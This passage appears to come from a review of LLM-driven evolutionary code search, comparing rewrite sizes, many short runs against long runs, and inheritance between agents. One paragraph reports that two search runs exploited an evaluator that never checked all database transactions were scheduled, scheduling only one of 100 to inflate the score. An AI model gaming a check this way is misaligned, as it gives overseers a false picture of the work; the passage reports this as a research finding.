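The extra rewrites were useful. On a problem of packing 26 circles into a square, the first of seven rewrites improved on its parent in 9.1% of replies, while at least one of the seven did so in 32.7%. On another mathematical problem, where lower values are better, asking for the rewrites together gave a final value 4.85% lower than asking for them one by one, with nearly the same number of programs.

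Yang and colleagues found that greater distance from the parent program did not reliably predict a larger immediate gain. Their analysis covers only a single step, so a distant program could still have better descendants. By the archive's distance measure, the last two rewrites in a reply were further from the parent than the first two. They ran without errors more often, but their gains were smaller when they ran.

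### Many short runs or one long run

People can also run the same search method several times from scratch. Each run is a new chance for an unusual first step, and an early mistake in one cannot affect the others. But with a fixed budget, more runs mean fewer edits in each, so a run may end before it completes a redesign that needs a series of repairs.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, examined this trade-off for evolved task programs. They ran three search methods on five problems, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. From these logs, they calculated the expected best score for any number of runs stopped at any round. The table shows the best way to spend about 800 rounds on three of the problems:

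| Problem | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing language models on servers (PRISM) | 4 runs of 196 | 36 runs of 22 | 7 runs of 115 |
| Moving data between clouds | 6 runs of 134 | 5 runs of 162 | 7 runs of 114 |
| Ordering database transactions | 4 runs of 198 | 13 runs of 60 | 19 runs of 40 |

The best way to split the budget into runs depends on both the method and the problem. In six of the nine cases, it was four to seven runs of more than 100 rounds each. No run lasted more than 200 rounds, and using up the budget took at least four runs, so it is unknown whether a single run of 800 rounds would have done better.

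Repeated runs sometimes produced a rare high score. On PRISM, the best of 40 runs scored 26.256 with both EvoX and OpenEvolve. All four methods that Ahmed and colleagues compared on PRISM also stopped at that score. Single AdaEvolve runs averaged 26.285, but the best of 40 reached 26.788. That run may have found a different kind of program, but Oved and colleagues compared only scores.

More runs also give a search more chances to find a flaw in the test. The evaluator for database transactions never checked that a program had scheduled all of them. Two of the 40 AdaEvolve runs exploited this by scheduling only one transaction out of 100, which raised the score to more than four times any earlier result. Such a program may differ greatly in structure from its seed.

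### What a child gains from its parent's work

*AGENTGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) gives evidence against the assumption behind the remedies so far, that a search stays too close to what it already has. Its agents build prediction models for Kaggle competitions, and the agents' own code does not change. The system keeps three current solutions and starts a new agent for each one in every round. The new agent usually starts with a copy of a previous agent's files, and its solution replaces the current one only if it scores higher.

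Agents that inherited files won 505 of 714 contests (70.7%), while agents that started from scratch won 8 of 45 (17.8%). The gap grew during the search. Agents that started from scratch won 37.5% of their contests in rounds 2 to 5 but none in rounds 16 to 20, when agents with inherited files still won 66.0%.

This is strong evidence that a new start rarely beats a well-developed solution immediately, but weaker evidence about which approach eventually produces the better result. An agent with inherited files began by re-running the best earlier solution and needed only a slight improvement to win, while a fresh agent had to make up all the earlier progress, usually in three experiments.

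Tan and colleagues therefore ran the whole system again with fresh starts only. They submitted the final solutions to Kaggle and calculated the share of human teams that each one beat, averaged over 16 competitions:

| Set-up | Human teams beaten |
|---|---|
| One agent in one long session | 61.2% |
| Fresh starts only, with the usual stopping rule | 65.8% |
| Fresh starts only, for all 20 rounds | 67.3% |
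| Inherited files | 71.1% |

With the same stopping rule, inheritance added 5.4 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 12.3), so the advantage is plausible but much less certain than it appears from the contest results. In one competition, fresh starts beat 96% of the teams, while the full system beat 80%.

An agent can also inherit earlier work without keeping its design. The system includes an instruction to use the old files as raw material for a substantially different solution, but Tan and colleagues left it off. They also didn't measure how much the structure of the solutions changed. Their results support keeping what earlier agents learned, which an agent could do while replacing the program.

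### How large rewrites fared

*Organon* gives more direct evidence about the size of changes because Ahmed and colleagues recorded the edits to its task programs. In a programming contest problem about enclosing territory, the seed scored 3.67 million. None of its first five children beat that score. Four scored at most 0.89 million, and two of those four were near-total rewrites. In another contest problem, the first children changed between 313 and 1,172 lines, and all scored worse than the seed.

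The agent responded by asking for smaller edits. Near the end of the territory run, it compared results by size:

| Lines changed | Edits that beat their parent | Average score compared with the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 11 of 18 | 1.3% higher |
| 20 to 140 | 24 of 61 | 6% higher |
| More than 140 | 1 of 11 | 32% lower |

The smallest edits succeeded most often, but medium edits produced larger gains on average. Selecting edits by success rate alone would have favoured the smallest ones and missed most of the improvement.

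An instruction to make structural changes to the best programs led to an 88-line edit that lost 8% and a 72-line edit that lost 54%. After seeing these losses, the agent limited the size of changes to its best programs.

The set-up put large edits at a disadvantage because the models that wrote them could not compile or run anything, whereas an agent with a shell could find and fix its mistakes. There were also only 11 of the largest edits, and nobody assigned the sizes at random. Size is an imperfect measure of structural change, since one seven-line edit in the same run raised the score by 35%.

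### When has leaving the starting design helped?

An agent is most likely to gain immediately from leaving its starting program when that program is weak. In *Organon*'s circle-packing run, almost any sensible program improved on the first one, and the sum of the radii rose from 0.96 to 2.60 within three attempts. The next 97 or so attempts raised it only to 2.64.

In some cases, the evaluator gave a good new design a low score. In the layer-normalisation run, none of the first eight programs beat the seed. The agent traced seven of the failures to a rule about an indented import line. After dealing with that, it produced a program that ran almost 16 times as fast as the standard version. A system that took the low scores as evidence against large changes would have missed that program.

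In a contest problem about stacking boxes, redesigns produced large gains only when they started from programs smaller than about 27 kilobytes. The system had been keeping the highest-scoring programs and discarding these compact ones, so the agent changed the rule to keep the best compact programs. Starting from compact programs did not help on another GPU problem, where thirteen such redesigns all fell short of the best program in their batch.

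Keeping weaker versions also helped in the LLM-SQL problem. One program was the best on one dataset but was dropped from the population because of its overall score. It had only one child, but all the leading programs descended from that child. An archive does not guarantee such variety, however, and one archive made a model's training templates converge faster.

A redesign based on an unlikely idea also needs further work before it helps, so in one *Organon* run, the agent stopped attempting deep redesigns once 14 or fewer attempts remained. Ahmed and colleagues ran each task once and did not test such decisions separately, so these cases show how a redesign can succeed but not how often.

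People have also helped agents move usefully away from their starting design by supplying an alternative themselves. Telling an agent mid-run to switch to a named training method raised its score, and giving a search several different seeds took it past the limit it had reached with one.

Self-rewriting agents provide less evidence about whether leaving the starting design helps. The Gödel Agent clearly succeeded by switching to exhaustive search in the Game of 24, where its starting method was poor and the new one worked immediately. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best lineage includes two lower-scoring versions, which shows that a temporary drop in score can lead to a better agent, but the later gain may have come from better tools within the same design.
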